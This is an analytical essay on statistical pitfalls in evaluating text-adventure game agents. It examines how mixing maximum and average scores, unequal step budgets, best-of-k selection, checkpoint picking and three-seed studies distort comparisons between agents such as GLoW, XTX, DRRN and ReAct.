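The largest change is on Deephome, where the average rose from 1 to 57.9, or to 58.8 with added commands. A score of 1 is also what the random agent of Hausknecht and colleagues earned, so in 2019 DRRN had apparently learned nothing useful there. The published figures rule out three explanations for the improvement:

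- The added commands did not cause it, since DRRN averages 57.9 without them.
- More training did not cause it. DRRN took 1.6 million steps in 2019 and only 800,000 in the rerun.
- Random events did not hold DRRN back in 2019. The original tests included them, but DRRN still averaged 58.2 on Deephome when Tuyls and colleagues switched them on.

The cause could be the newer version of Jericho, a different episode limit, or changes to the agent's code and settings. The newer version of Jericho did not help every agent. RC-DQN, another reinforcement-learning agent, scored 1.0 on Deephome in both the rerun and the older results. The papers don't contain enough detail to decide between these causes, so researchers who want to compare a new agent with DRRN should run DRRN themselves, with the same version of Jericho and episode limit.

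Kim and Hwang also list DRRN at 1,000,000 steps, which does not match the source. Hausknecht and colleagues trained it for 100,000 updates with data from 16 parallel games, or 1.6 million steps in total. One million is the step count of Template-DQN, another agent in the Hausknecht paper, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

### Where the other scores come from

The remaining columns mix several sources and at least one further kind of score.

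- KG-A2C and RC-DQN: these reinforcement-learning agents have the same scores in a comparison table by Shi and colleagues, wherever the two papers cover the same game. That table calls the first agent KG-A2C-Hard, a version that must choose its commands from the valid-action list. The scores for Enchanter and Zork3 come from elsewhere, possibly from another version of the agent.
- MC-LAVE: its scores also match the ones in the paper by Shi and colleagues.
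- MC-DML: eight of its ten scores come from Shi and colleagues. They did not test Enchanter or Zork3, so Kim and Hwang presumably ran the program on those two games themselves.
- The five language-model agents: Kim and Hwang ran these and recorded the maximum of each run.

MC-DML apparently plays one real game per run. Its reported score is the result of that game, averaged over three runs, rather than a maximum over many episodes or an average over the end of training. During planning, the agent tries a huge number of continuations, some of which may score higher than the moves it finally plays. The best score in any continuation would be the closest equivalent of GLoW's maximum, because GLoW also explores repeatedly from saved positions, but Shi and colleagues do not report it. The Zork1 comparison, in which GLoW leads MC-DML 73.0 to 48.66, is therefore between the best of many attempts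 and the result of a single game.

Mixing maximum and average scores also affects how simple language-model agents appear to compare with the others. Kim and Hwang describe ReAct, Reflexion and ICRL as on par with KG-A2C and RC-DQN. On Zork1, the three agents have maximum scores of 48.3, 48.0 and 51.7, higher than the average scores of 38.8 for RC-DQN and 40.2 for KG-A2C. But in the rerun by Tuyls and colleagues, RC-DQN had a maximum of 53.0, slightly above all three. No maximum is available for KG-A2C.

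Kim and Hwang count GLoW as first overall on three of ten games (Enchanter, Zork3 and Ztuu). After the check, it remains first only on Ztuu, where several agents have no score. Shi and colleagues say they left out some results because earlier researchers had found loops in Ztuu that let a player collect points without limit. An agent that found such a loop could have an enormous maximum score. GLoW's score of 29.3 out of 100 is no evidence that it used one.

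The comparison among the five language-model agents is much more reliable, because all of them use the same model, the same way of choosing commands and the same kind of score. Within this group, GLoW has the highest maximum score on seven of ten games. The main remaining doubt is whether the replayed steps gave GLoW and IGE a larger budget than the other three.

### Why one language-model agent scores 0 and another 48.3

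Shi and colleagues also tested a language model without tree search, and it earned 0 points on Zork1. ReAct, the corresponding agent in Kim and Hwang's table, earned 48.3. The difference is larger than the one between DRRN and GLoW in the same table, but the two set-ups have little in common:

| | Agent with 0 points | Agent with 48.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 mini |
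| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Possible commands | only those on the valid-action list | the list as a suggestion, plus free typing |
| Reasoning | no written reasoning | a written thought before each command |
| Attempts per run | probably one game | 20 episodes of up to 50 steps |
| Reported score | points earned in the game | highest score in any episode |

Kim and Hwang attribute the difference to their mix of listed commands and free typing. The mix may well have helped, but the list alone can't explain the difference because the agent that scored 0 points had it too. The newer agent also uses a later model, is told its current score, and writes down its reasoning before it acts. Shi and colleagues ask for only a single number in the prompt they print for choosing commands.

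Temperature, which sets how random a model's replies are, affects how much repeated attempts can raise the maximum score. At a temperature of 0.1, the model gives nearly the same reply each time it sees the same text. Shi and colleagues found that their agent often got stuck in loops, so their program made it take a random action after five repetitions. Playing the game 20 times might not have helped such an agent much. At a temperature of 0.5, the episodes differ more, and the reported score is the best of the 20.

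The same pattern appears when the agents can learn from their mistakes. Shi and colleagues gave a second agent up to three written reflections on its earlier games, and it earned 5 points on Zork1. Kim and Hwang's Reflexion agent works similarly but plays 20 episodes, and its maximum score is 48.0. The Reflexion agent does no better than ReAct on Zork1, so reflection probably explains little of the difference between the two papers on that game.

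A researcher could separate these causes by changing one setting at a time. The easiest test is to calculate the average score of ReAct's 20 episodes, which requires no new games. If the average is close to 48, the agent plays well in most episodes, and most of the improvement must come from the model or the prompt. If it is closer to 10, much of the difference comes from reporting the best of 20 attempts. The researcher could then run GPT-3.5 Turbo with the newer prompt and GPT-4.1 mini with the older one.

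In the game Detective, ReAct's maximum score was 113.3 points, while the random agent of Hausknecht and colleagues averaged 113.7. The random agent also had 1,000 steps per run, but its episodes were longer. ReAct's best episode was therefore about as good as the random agent's average. Without ReAct's average score, readers cannot tell whether it usually did much worse.

### The 2026 version of the GLoW paper

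Kim and Hwang presented a revised version of their work at a machine-learning conference in 2026. Neither the abstract nor the slides mention a correction to the XTX scores.

The revised version adds runs with GPT-4.1, a larger model than the GPT-4.1 mini used in the first version. According to Kim and Hwang's slides, GLoW with GPT-4.1 surpasses XTX on five of six games and scores highest of any method on four. The six are the harder games in the original table: Zork1, Zork3, Enchanter, Deephome, Ludicorp and Balances.

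These claims depend on which XTX scores the comparison uses. XTX's maximum scores on the six games are 11% to 48% higher than its averages. A score of 85 on Deephome, for example, would beat XTX's average of 77.7 but not its maximum of 92.3. With the smaller model, GLoW was already above XTX's average on two games and within about five points of it on two more. A modest improvement could therefore produce most of the reported wins over the averages, even if GLoW still scored below the maxima. To beat XTX on maximum score, GLoW would need more than 152.7 points on Zork1, 92.3 on Deephome, 91.0 on Ludicorp, 66.7 on Enchanter, 26.7 on Balances and 5.0 on Zork3.

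## Why a maximum rises with the number of attempts

XTX has higher maximum scores than GLoW on all eight games in the corrected comparison, but it also played far more episodes. An agent that plays more episodes will usually have a higher maximum even if it never gets better at the game. How much higher depends on how widely its scores vary.

### The same agent with 20 and with 20,000 episodes

Suppose an agent plays a text adventure in episodes of 50 steps. It does not learn, and no episode affects another. An episode earns 10 points with probability 0.90, 40 points with probability 0.09 and 100 points with probability 0.01. The mean score per episode is 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 40 + 0.01 × 100 = 13.6 points.

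Let F(x) be the probability that one episode scores x or less. The maximum score over n episodes is x or less only if every episode scores x or less. If the episodes are independent, the probability of this is F(x)ⁿ.

In the example, F(10) = 0.90 and F(40) = 0.99. For 20 episodes:

- The maximum is 10 with a probability of 0.90²⁰ = 0.122.
- It is 40 or less with a probability of 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, so it is exactly 40 with a probability of 0.818 − 0.122 = 0.696.
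- It is 100 with the remaining probability of 0.182.

The expected maximum is 0.122 × 10 + 0.696 × 40 + 0.182 × 100, or about 47.3. For n episodes, it is 100 − 30 × 0.90ⁿ − 60 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Episodes | Steps | Chance that the maximum is 100 | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1% | 13.6 |
| 5 | 250 | 4.9% | 25.2 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 18.2% | 47.3 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 63.4% | 78.0 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 99.3% | 99.6 |
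| 20,000 | 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 100.0 |

If a table listed this agent once with 1,000 steps and once with a million, the second score would be more than twice the first. Smaller differences in budget matter too. With GLoW's estimated 1,680 steps instead of 1,000, the agent could play 33 episodes, and its expected maximum would rise from 47.3 to 56.0.

Comparing maximums instead of averages can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent scores exactly 30 points in every episode. Its average is more than twice the first agent's, and its maximum is 30 however often it plays. But from the eighth episode on, the first agent has the higher expected maximum. Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) warned in *Let's Play Again* that in Atari research a maximum can be extremely misleading when the agents' scores vary by very different amounts.

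ReAct's maximum on Zork1 is 48.3 over 20 episodes, close to the invented agent's 47.3. The match is a coincidence, but it means that an agent can average below 14 and still reach a maximum of about 48.

### Estimating the best of k episodes from a longer record

A researcher who has recorded n episodes of an agent can estimate what its maximum would have been with only k of them. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, derive a formula for this from order statistics, which are the scores sorted from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ:

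best of k = Σ xᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from the n recorded ones. The score xᵢ is the highest in C(i − 1, k − 1) of those sets, because the other k − 1 episodes must come from the i − 1 episodes below it. The formula therefore gives the average of the best score over every set of k episodes. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated experiments equals the true expected maximum.

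Suppose the agent in the example played 20 episodes and scored 10 points in 18 of them and 40 in the other two. To estimate the best of five:

1. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 sets of five episodes.
2. C(18, 5) = 8,568 of them, or 55.3%, contain only scores of 10.
3. The other 44.7% contain at least one score of 40.
4. The estimate is 0.553 × 10 + 0.447 × 40 = 23.4.

The true value is 25.2. This estimate is a little low because none of the 20 episodes happened to score 100. A record with such a score would usually give an estimate above 25.2.

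The numbers of sets become enormous for long records. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) avoids this by cancelling common factors before multiplying. A simple way to do the same is to start with the highest score, which has weight k / n, and work down the list. To get the weight of the next lower score, multiply the current weight by (i − k) / (i − 1), where i is the current score's position counted from the lowest.

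The formula works only for k up to n. A researcher can use a log of 20,000 episodes to estimate the expected maximum over 20, but not the reverse. In the example, about four out of five 20-episode records don't contain the score of 100. When two agents have different budgets, the researcher should therefore reduce the larger one.

### The same formula in coding tests

Researchers who test language models on programming use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from n attempts, of which c are correct:

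pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. Pass@k is the best-of-k formula for a score that is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If "success" means earning at least 40 points, the 20 recorded episodes above have a pass@5 of 0.447, and the estimated best of five is 10 + 30 × 0.447 = 23.4, as before. With more possible scores, the formula adds one such term for each step from a score to the next higher one. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this way of splitting a score into thresholds.

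Chen and colleagues tested their model Codex on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The model was the same in both tests, so a table that listed the two percentages without the number of attempts would be as misleading as one that mixed 20-episode and 20,000-episode maxima.

Their results also show why the calculation has to be done separately for each problem or game. For three of the problems, the model's chance of a correct attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, it would almost certainly solve the first two and have a 39% chance of solving the third, for an average of about 80%. Averaging the three chances first, to 0.358, and then calculating the result of 100 attempts would give almost exactly 100%.

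Settings that are good for one attempt may be poor for many. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for 100. A game-playing agent tuned for its maximum score may therefore have a lower average than it could have, and one tuned for its average may have a lower maximum.

### Two ways to estimate the best result

Reporting an expected maximum for each budget is familiar from the search for good training settings. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting the expected best result against the number of settings tried. They ran 50 random trials each for a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a neural network that rated the sentiment of sentences. The simple classifier had the higher expected best result with fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network did with more.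 Reporting only the best result of each would have hidden this dependence on the budget.

Such curves use the share of recorded results that are x or less in place of F(x), and raise that share to the power k. In the 20-episode record, 90% of the scores are 10 and the rest are 40, so the estimated best of five is 40 − 30 × 0.90⁵ = 22.3, compared with 23.4 from the other formula. The estimated best of 20 is 36.4, although the highest of the 20 recorded scores is 40.

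Tang and colleagues proved that this method's estimates are too low on average. It amounts to drawing k results from the record and putting each one back, so the same result can appear several times, which leaves fewer chances to draw a high one. In one of their simulations, with 25 recorded trials, this error put the weaker of two networks ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also found that the bootstrap, a common way of calculating error margins, works poorly for maxima. For a best of 20 from 50 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

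In their reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge and colleagues accepted that their formula was biased but still recommended it, because estimates from the unbiased formula vary more from one experiment to the next. When they repeatedly drew 15 to 30 trials from a larger set and compared two models, using the unbiased formula led to the wrong choice of better model more often.

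That test used k = n, where the unbiased formula returns the highest recorded score. The choice of formula matters much less for a researcher who has thousands of episodes and wants the best of 20, because repeated draws of the same episode are rare. If k is close to n, recording more episodes is better than choosing between them. A report should give both k and n.

### Learning, archives and score limits

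The calculation assumes that episodes are independent and have the same score distribution. In Kim and Hwang's table, this assumption fits ReAct best, since they describe its 20 episodes as independent. It does not hold for most of the other agents.

Agents that learn improve during the run. Suppose that after ten episodes, the example agent's chances of scoring 10, 40 and 100 points become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Its expected maximum over all 20 episodes is then 66.4, compared with 47.3 without learning. The expected maximum now rises from episode to episode partly because the agent plays better and partly because it has had more attempts.

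The best-of-k formula can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of more attempts because it ignores the order of the episodes. The expected best of the first five episodes is 25.2 and that of the last five is 43.7. The formula would give a value in between, which doesn't describe any stage of training. A researcher can avoid this by saving the agent at a chosen point, turning off learning and playing new episodes. The same applies to Reflexion and ICRL, which learn through their prompts.

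An archive of earlier positions has a stronger effect. Suppose every 100-point episode in the example passes through the position with 40 points, and one in ten episodes that reach it continues to 100. An agent without an archive has to reach that position again in each episode, while an agent with one has to reach it only once and then has a one-in-ten chance of 100 points in every later episode. Over 20 episodes, the archive raises the chance of finding 100 points from 18% to 64% and the expected maximum from 47.3 to 74.5, although the agent plays no better from any given position.

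This is a real advantage of methods like GLoW and IGE, but it means that one lucky episode affects all later ones, so a GLoW run of 20 episodes counts as one attempt rather than 20 separate ones. Three runs give three maxima, and only those can go into the formula.

A maximum stops rising with further attempts once the agent has reached the score limit. The five agents of Tuyls and colleagues that reached the full 30 points on Library had the same maximum but averages between 24.2 and 28.5.

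Short episodes also limit the score an agent can reach. The walkthrough of the game Anchorhead that Cui and colleagues followed earns 5% of the points by step 50, 11% by step 100 and 99% by step 1,000. An agent that splits 1,000 steps into 20 episodes of 50 will have trouble getting far beyond 5% in any of them, unless it can continue from saved positions. With a single episode of 1,000 steps it could in principle earn nearly all the points, but it would have only one attempt. How much repeated play can raise the maximum therefore depends on the length of the episodes as well as the total number of steps.

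### Choosing the best run, checkpoint or setting

Researchers can take a maximum at several points in an experiment, and each one raises the reported score. The agent in the example averages 13.6 per episode, and its expected maximum over a run of 20 episodes is 47.3. If a researcher reports only the best of three runs, the score is the maximum of 60 episodes, which is 67.1 on average. Kim and Hwang avoid the second maximum by averaging the maxima of their three runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) plots the best result across seeds, but notes that this result depends on the number of seeds and estimates neither average performance nor the limit of what a model can do.

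Choosing the best of several settings also raises the reported score. Suppose someone tests five settings that make no difference, with three runs each, and reports the highest average maximum. In the example, that score would be 65.8 on average instead of 47.3.

Kim and Hwang took the same risk when they chose among five values for one of GLoW's settings, because they tested the values on six games that also appear in their main results. On Zork1, the chosen value scored 73.0 and the other four scored between 59.0 and 67.3. The effect is probably much smaller than in the example, since they chose one value for all six games and GLoW's scores on Zork1 varied less between runs, but some of the chosen value's lead could still be luck. Luck could raise XTX's scores more, because XTX uses separate settings for each game.

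*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes two Atari agents whose published scores were the best of several results. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older agent, DER, the same way, it far outscored CURL, which had been presented as an improvement on it. SUNRISE's developers picked the best of eight settings for each game. When Agarwal and colleagues did the same for DER, using eight values of a dummy setting that had no effect, they reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

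A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved during training, and papers often report the best one. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for simulated household robots, compares each run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five. The best checkpoint's success rate was 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher on average, depending on the method. Each run had about 20 checkpoints, each tested on 100 episodes. If all 20 had a true success rate of 50%, the highest measured rate would be about 9 points above that by chance alone.

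Some agents really do get worse late in training, so not all of the difference is luck. On a dishwasher-closing task, one method reached 97.0% at its best checkpoints and ended at 27.2%, a gap far too large for chance. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from the fact that an agent's final version may not be its best. Keeping an earlier checkpoint is therefore reasonable, as long as its reported score does not come from the test used to select it.

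Small tests make the problem worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) selected a checkpoint that had answered 66.7% of about 36 trivia questions correctly. That checkpoint scored 55.6% on a 500-question test. But the choice of checkpoint does not always change the conclusion. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), selecting the best checkpoint added 1.7 to 2.0 points compared with a fixed amount of training, and it helped the competing methods slightly more than the new ones. The main results held, though several leads of less than a point reversed.

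### A measured case: Chatbot Arena

The website Chatbot Arena scores language models by asking people to compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site.

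To measure the effect, two identical copies of one of Cohere's models were submitted. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference was entirely due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and part of that difference may have been real.

Luck raises the best score among 27 versions more than the better score of two. Each of the identical copies had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If this is a 95% interval and all 27 versions had been equally good, the best score would have been about 21 points too high on average, compared with about 6 for the better of two copies. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so Meta's actual gain is unknown.

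Testing the winner again on its own removes the bias. Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that a single fresh score gives an unbiased estimate, though it can still be far off. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) follows this principle by choosing checkpoints on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. For GLoW, three new runs with the chosen setting would take 3,000 steps per game by Kim and Hwang's count, a fifth of what the search for the setting took.

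### Maximum scores when discovery is the aim

Researchers who study hard-exploration games can object that they want to know whether an agent ever gets past an obstacle, and that an average over many failed episodes would hide a success.

This is a good reason to report a maximum, but the number of attempts still matters. Agarwal and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that a user could run an algorithm N times and keep the best result. They answer that the user is then running a different algorithm, made up of N runs and a selection. The N runs together produce only one result of this new algorithm, so a proper test has to repeat the whole procedure several times.

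Kim and Hwang do this for their own language-model agents by repeating each run three times. Apart from the question of replayed steps, it is legitimate to report that GLoW reached an average maximum of 73.0 on Zork1 over three runs of 1,000 steps. If a report says only that GLoW scores 73.0 on Zork1, readers can't properly compare it with another agent, because they don't know that the score is an average maximum or how many runs and steps it took.

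The probability of getting past a specific obstacle within a given budget is often easier to interpret than an expected maximum. The agent in the example has an 18% chance of finding the 100 points within 20 episodes and a 63% chance within 100. It needs 459 episodes, or 22,950 steps, for a 99% chance. An agent that reliably found the points in 1,000 steps would be much better at exploration, although both agents would have a maximum of 100 after a million steps.

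## What three random seeds can and cannot show

GLoW's score of 73.0 on Zork1 is the mean of three runs' maximum scores. Three runs with new seeds would give a different mean. Papers on text games usually indicate the size of this variation with a number after a ± sign. That number can be any of several quantities, and with three runs none of them directly shows how far off the mean may be.

### From three scores to an interval

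Take three runs with maximum scores of 40, 40 and 100, which have a mean of 60.

1. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs scatter around the mean. The squared distances from 60 are 400, 400 and 1,600. Their sum divided by n − 1 = 2 is 1,200, and the square root of that is 34.6.
2. The standard error measures how far the mean of n runs typically lies from the mean of a very large number of runs. It is the standard deviation divided by √n, here 34.6 ÷ 1.73 = 20.0.
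3. The 95% t-interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. For three runs the multiplier is 4.30, so the interval is 60 ± 86.

Step 1 divides by n − 1 instead of n because three scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 95% of intervals built this way contain the true mean. The multiplier is 1.96 for large samples but much higher for three runs, because the standard deviation is itself an estimate and three scores can easily lie close together by luck.

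| Runs | Multiplier | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

Going from three runs to ten makes the interval about three and a half times narrower. Going from ten to thirty only halves it.

### Three seeds of the 10/40/100 agent

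Game scores often don't follow a bell curve. The invented agent that earns 10, 40 or 100 points per episode has a mean maximum of 47.3 over 20 episodes, with a standard deviation of 26.7. Each run misses the 100 points with a probability of 0.818, so a study with three seeds never sees them with a probability of 0.818³, or 55%. These are the results that such a study could report:

| Maxima of the three runs | Share of studies | 95% t-interval |
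|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 33.8% | 40 ± 0 |
| 40, 40, 100 | 26.5% | 60 ± 86 |
| 10, 40, 40 | 17.7% | 30 ± 43 |
| 10, 40, 100 | 9.2% | 50 ± 114 |
| 40, 100, 100 | 6.9% | 80 ± 86 |
| all other combinations | 5.9% | |

In a third of studies, the three runs agree exactly and the paper reports "40.0 ± 0.0", an interval that misses the true mean of 47.3. Across all studies, the 95% interval contains the true mean only 65% of the time. If a researcher compared this agent with a copy of itself, using three seeds for each, the two means would differ by 20 points or more about half the time.

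Entries of ±0.0 are common in published tables, and Shi and colleagues report four for MC-DML. On Pentari, the agent scored the maximum of 70 points in all three runs. On Library, Balances and Temple, its score was below the maximum and identical across the three runs, probably because it stopped at the same obstacle. That doesn't show that a fourth run would stop there too. Even if each run had a 63% chance of ending with a different score, three runs would all end with this one with a probability of 0.37³, or 5%. With ten identical runs, the chance of a different score that gives the same 5% probability falls from 63% to 26%.

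### Two published entries, worked backwards

With only three runs, a reader can sometimes recover the individual scores from the reported mean and spread. Shi and colleagues report MC-DML's score on Detective as 346.67 ± 9.43, so the three scores must add up to 1,040. Scores of 340, 340 and 360 fit, because their squared distances from the mean add up to 266.7 and √(266.7 ÷ 3) = 9.43. The researchers seem to have divided by n, since dividing by n − 1 would give 11.55 and the standard error would be 6.67. If each score was a whole number, no other three scores match the reported figures under any of these formulas.

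I reconstructed these scores because the paper does not list the individual runs. If the reconstruction is right, only one of the three runs earned all 360 points, although Shi and colleagues write that the agent completes Detective fully. The 95% interval is 346.7 ± 28.7, or 318 to 375. Its upper end is above the highest possible score because the formula does not account for score limits. The interval also contains the averages of KG-A2C (338) and MC-LAVE (330), so three runs are not enough to establish that MC-DML is the best of the three agents on this game.

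In the GLoW paper, Kim and Hwang call the ± figures standard errors in the caption of their main table, but standard deviations in their description of the experiments and their reproducibility statement. The entry for ICRL on Balances suggests that they are standard deviations. Its score is 11.7 ± 2.4, which fits runs of 10, 10 and 15 if points on Balances come in fives. The standard deviation of these scores is 2.36 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by n, which rounds to the reported 2.4. Dividing by n − 1 instead gives 2.89, and the standard error is 1.67.

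On Enchanter, GLoW scored 61.7 ± 20.1. Every average for this game in the paper is consistent with scores in multiples of five. Under that assumption, the only three scores that fit are 45, 50 and 90:

- The mean is 185 ÷ 3 = 61.7.
- The squared distances from it add up to 1,216.7, and √(1,216.7 ÷ 3) = 20.1.
- With n − 1, the standard deviation is 24.7, and the standard error is 14.2.
- The 95% interval is 61.7 ± 4.30 × 14.2, or 61.7 ± 61.3.

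The interval runs from almost 0 to 123. These scores are also reconstructed, but the interval depends only on the mean and the printed standard deviation. For three runs and a standard deviation that divides by n, the half-width is 4.30 ÷ √2, or about 3.04, times the printed standard deviation. Readers can apply this to any entry in the table.

GLoW's whole lead on Enchanter comes from one run that scored 90 points. The other two runs average 47.5, less than IGE's 50.0 and XTX's average of 52.0. The 95% interval for the difference between GLoW and IGE runs from GLoW being more than 40 points behind to more than 60 ahead. The 90 may reflect a real strength of GLoW, since its archive lets the rest of a run build on one good discovery. But three runs are too few to tell whether GLoW scores this high once in three attempts or once in thirty.

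Three runs are enough to support some of GLoW's other results. On Zork1, it leads ICRL, the next-best language-model agent, by 21.3 points, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 8 to 34 points for the difference. Three runs are enough here because the gap is large and both agents' scores varied little. The agents' separate intervals overlap slightly even though the difference is clearly above zero, so an interval for the difference is more informative than a check for overlap.

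### Pooling games: the Atari 100k study

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* measures how much using only a few runs matters for a whole benchmark. Atari 100k has 26 games, and an agent may take only 100,000 steps in each, or two to three hours of play. Most published results came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran five well-known agents 100 times on every game and scored each run by its average over 100 episodes after training. They then drew small sets of these runs to see what a typical paper would have reported.

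To combine games, researchers rescale each score so that a random agent scores 0 and an average human scores 1, then usually report the median over the 26 games. This median varied so much that it took 50 to 100 runs per game to get a reliable figure. It was also biased. For an agent called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's mean improvement of 0.08 over a competitor.

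Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs have rescaled scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 5.0. The mean is 0.85, higher than seven of the eight scores, because the run that scored 5.0 raises it so much. The interquartile mean is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.275. It excludes the outlier but uses more data than the median, so it needs far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

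In hard-exploration games, discarding the top quarter of runs can remove the successes the researcher wants to measure. The 10/40/100 agent finds the 100 points in 18% of its runs. Over many runs its interquartile mean is 40, and it would still be 40 if the agent never found the 100 points. A study of exploration that uses the interquartile mean should also report how often each agent got past the obstacle.

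Agarwal and colleagues calculate their intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the recorded runs:

1. For each game with N recorded runs, draw N scores at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Pool the drawn scores from all games and calculate the interquartile mean.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

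"Stratified" means that every resample contains the same number of runs from each game. To test the method, the researchers ran one agent, DER, 200 times and checked how often intervals computed from a few runs contained the result of all 200. With ten runs per game, the intervals contained it about as often as they should. With three, they were too narrow, even though three runs on 26 games give 78 scores.

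For a single game, many of the intervals were still too narrow at 30 runs, and three runs are a particularly bad case. A resample of three runs has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of being the lowest score three times, and the same chance of being the highest score three times. Since 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the middle 95% of the resampled means always runs from the lowest score to the highest. For the reconstructed Enchanter runs, that interval would be 45 to 90. Even if scores were spread symmetrically around the true mean, all three would fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the supposed 95% interval would contain the mean only 75% of the time.

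The researchers also propose a score profile, a curve that shows what fraction of all runs scored above each level. With three runs on each of ten games, one extreme run can move the curve by at most 1/30 at any point. Where two agents' curves cross, one agent is better at reaching modest scores and the other at reaching high ones, a difference that an average would hide.

Several published rankings looked different afterwards:

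- On Atari 100k, DER may be better than an agent called OTR, although the published scores put OTR ahead.
- On Atari with 200 million frames, M-IQN's developers had claimed a better median than that of Rainbow, an established agent, but the two intervals overlap strikingly.
- On six simulated robot-control tasks, most methods did not consistently rank above the methods they claimed to improve on.
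- On Procgen, a set of 16 games, UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of outscoring PLR, a method it had claimed to beat.

Wide intervals don't show that two agents are equally good. SPR's improvement over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but became significant with more. A paper with three runs can therefore miss a real improvement as well as report a false one.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails for a maximum

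The bootstrap works for means and interquartile means because resampled values fall on both sides of the estimate. A resampled maximum can never be higher than the highest recorded score. In a resample of n scores, each draw misses the top score with a probability of 1 − 1/n, so the resample contains it with a probability of

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

If only one of n episodes reached the top score, the probability that a resample drawn with replacement includes that episode is 0.704 for n = 3, 0.651 for n = 10 and 0.642 for n = 20, and it approaches 1 − 1/e = 0.632 as n grows. In a long record, about 63% of the resampled maxima therefore equal the top score and the rest are lower. Collecting more episodes does not remove this concentration at a single value. The upper end of the interval is always the recorded maximum, no matter how likely another run is to score higher.

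For the 20-episode record with 18 scores of 10 and two of 40, the maximum of a resample is 40 with a probability of 88% and 10 otherwise. The 95% interval is therefore 10 to 40, which excludes the true expected maximum of 47.3. The interval also misses the true value for every other record that lacks a score of 100. Since 82% of 20-episode records lack one, the "95%" interval contains the true value only about 18% of the time.

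One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer than the n recorded scores in each resample. With 2,000 recorded episodes and draws of 20, the top score appears in about 1% of the resamples, so a single lucky episode no longer dominates. The method requires independent episodes and many more recorded episodes than the number drawn.

It is safer to repeat the whole run, as Kim and Hwang do, and calculate a t-interval from the maxima. The interval will still be unreliable with three runs, but it improves with more runs.

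### How many runs to make

To compare two agents, a researcher first has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. If the scores of both agents have a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs for each agent is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ², or about 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if one exists. For σ = 26.7, the standard deviation of the example agent's maximum, the formula gives these numbers:

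| Difference to detect | Runs per agent | Steps per agent at 1,000 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 5 | 5,000 |
| 30 points | 13 | 13,000 |
| 20 points | 28 | 28,000 |
| 10 points | 112 | 112,000 |
| 5 points | 448 | 448,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula slightly underestimates that number when it is very small, so one or two extra runs are sensible in those cases.

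When the agents have different standard deviations, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ². On Enchanter, the standard deviations are 24.7 for GLoW and 8.7 for IGE, after correcting for division by n. Confirming a lead of 11.7 points would take about 40 runs of each agent. Kim and Hwang put the cost of a run at $4 to $6, so the 80 runs for this one game would cost $320 to $480.

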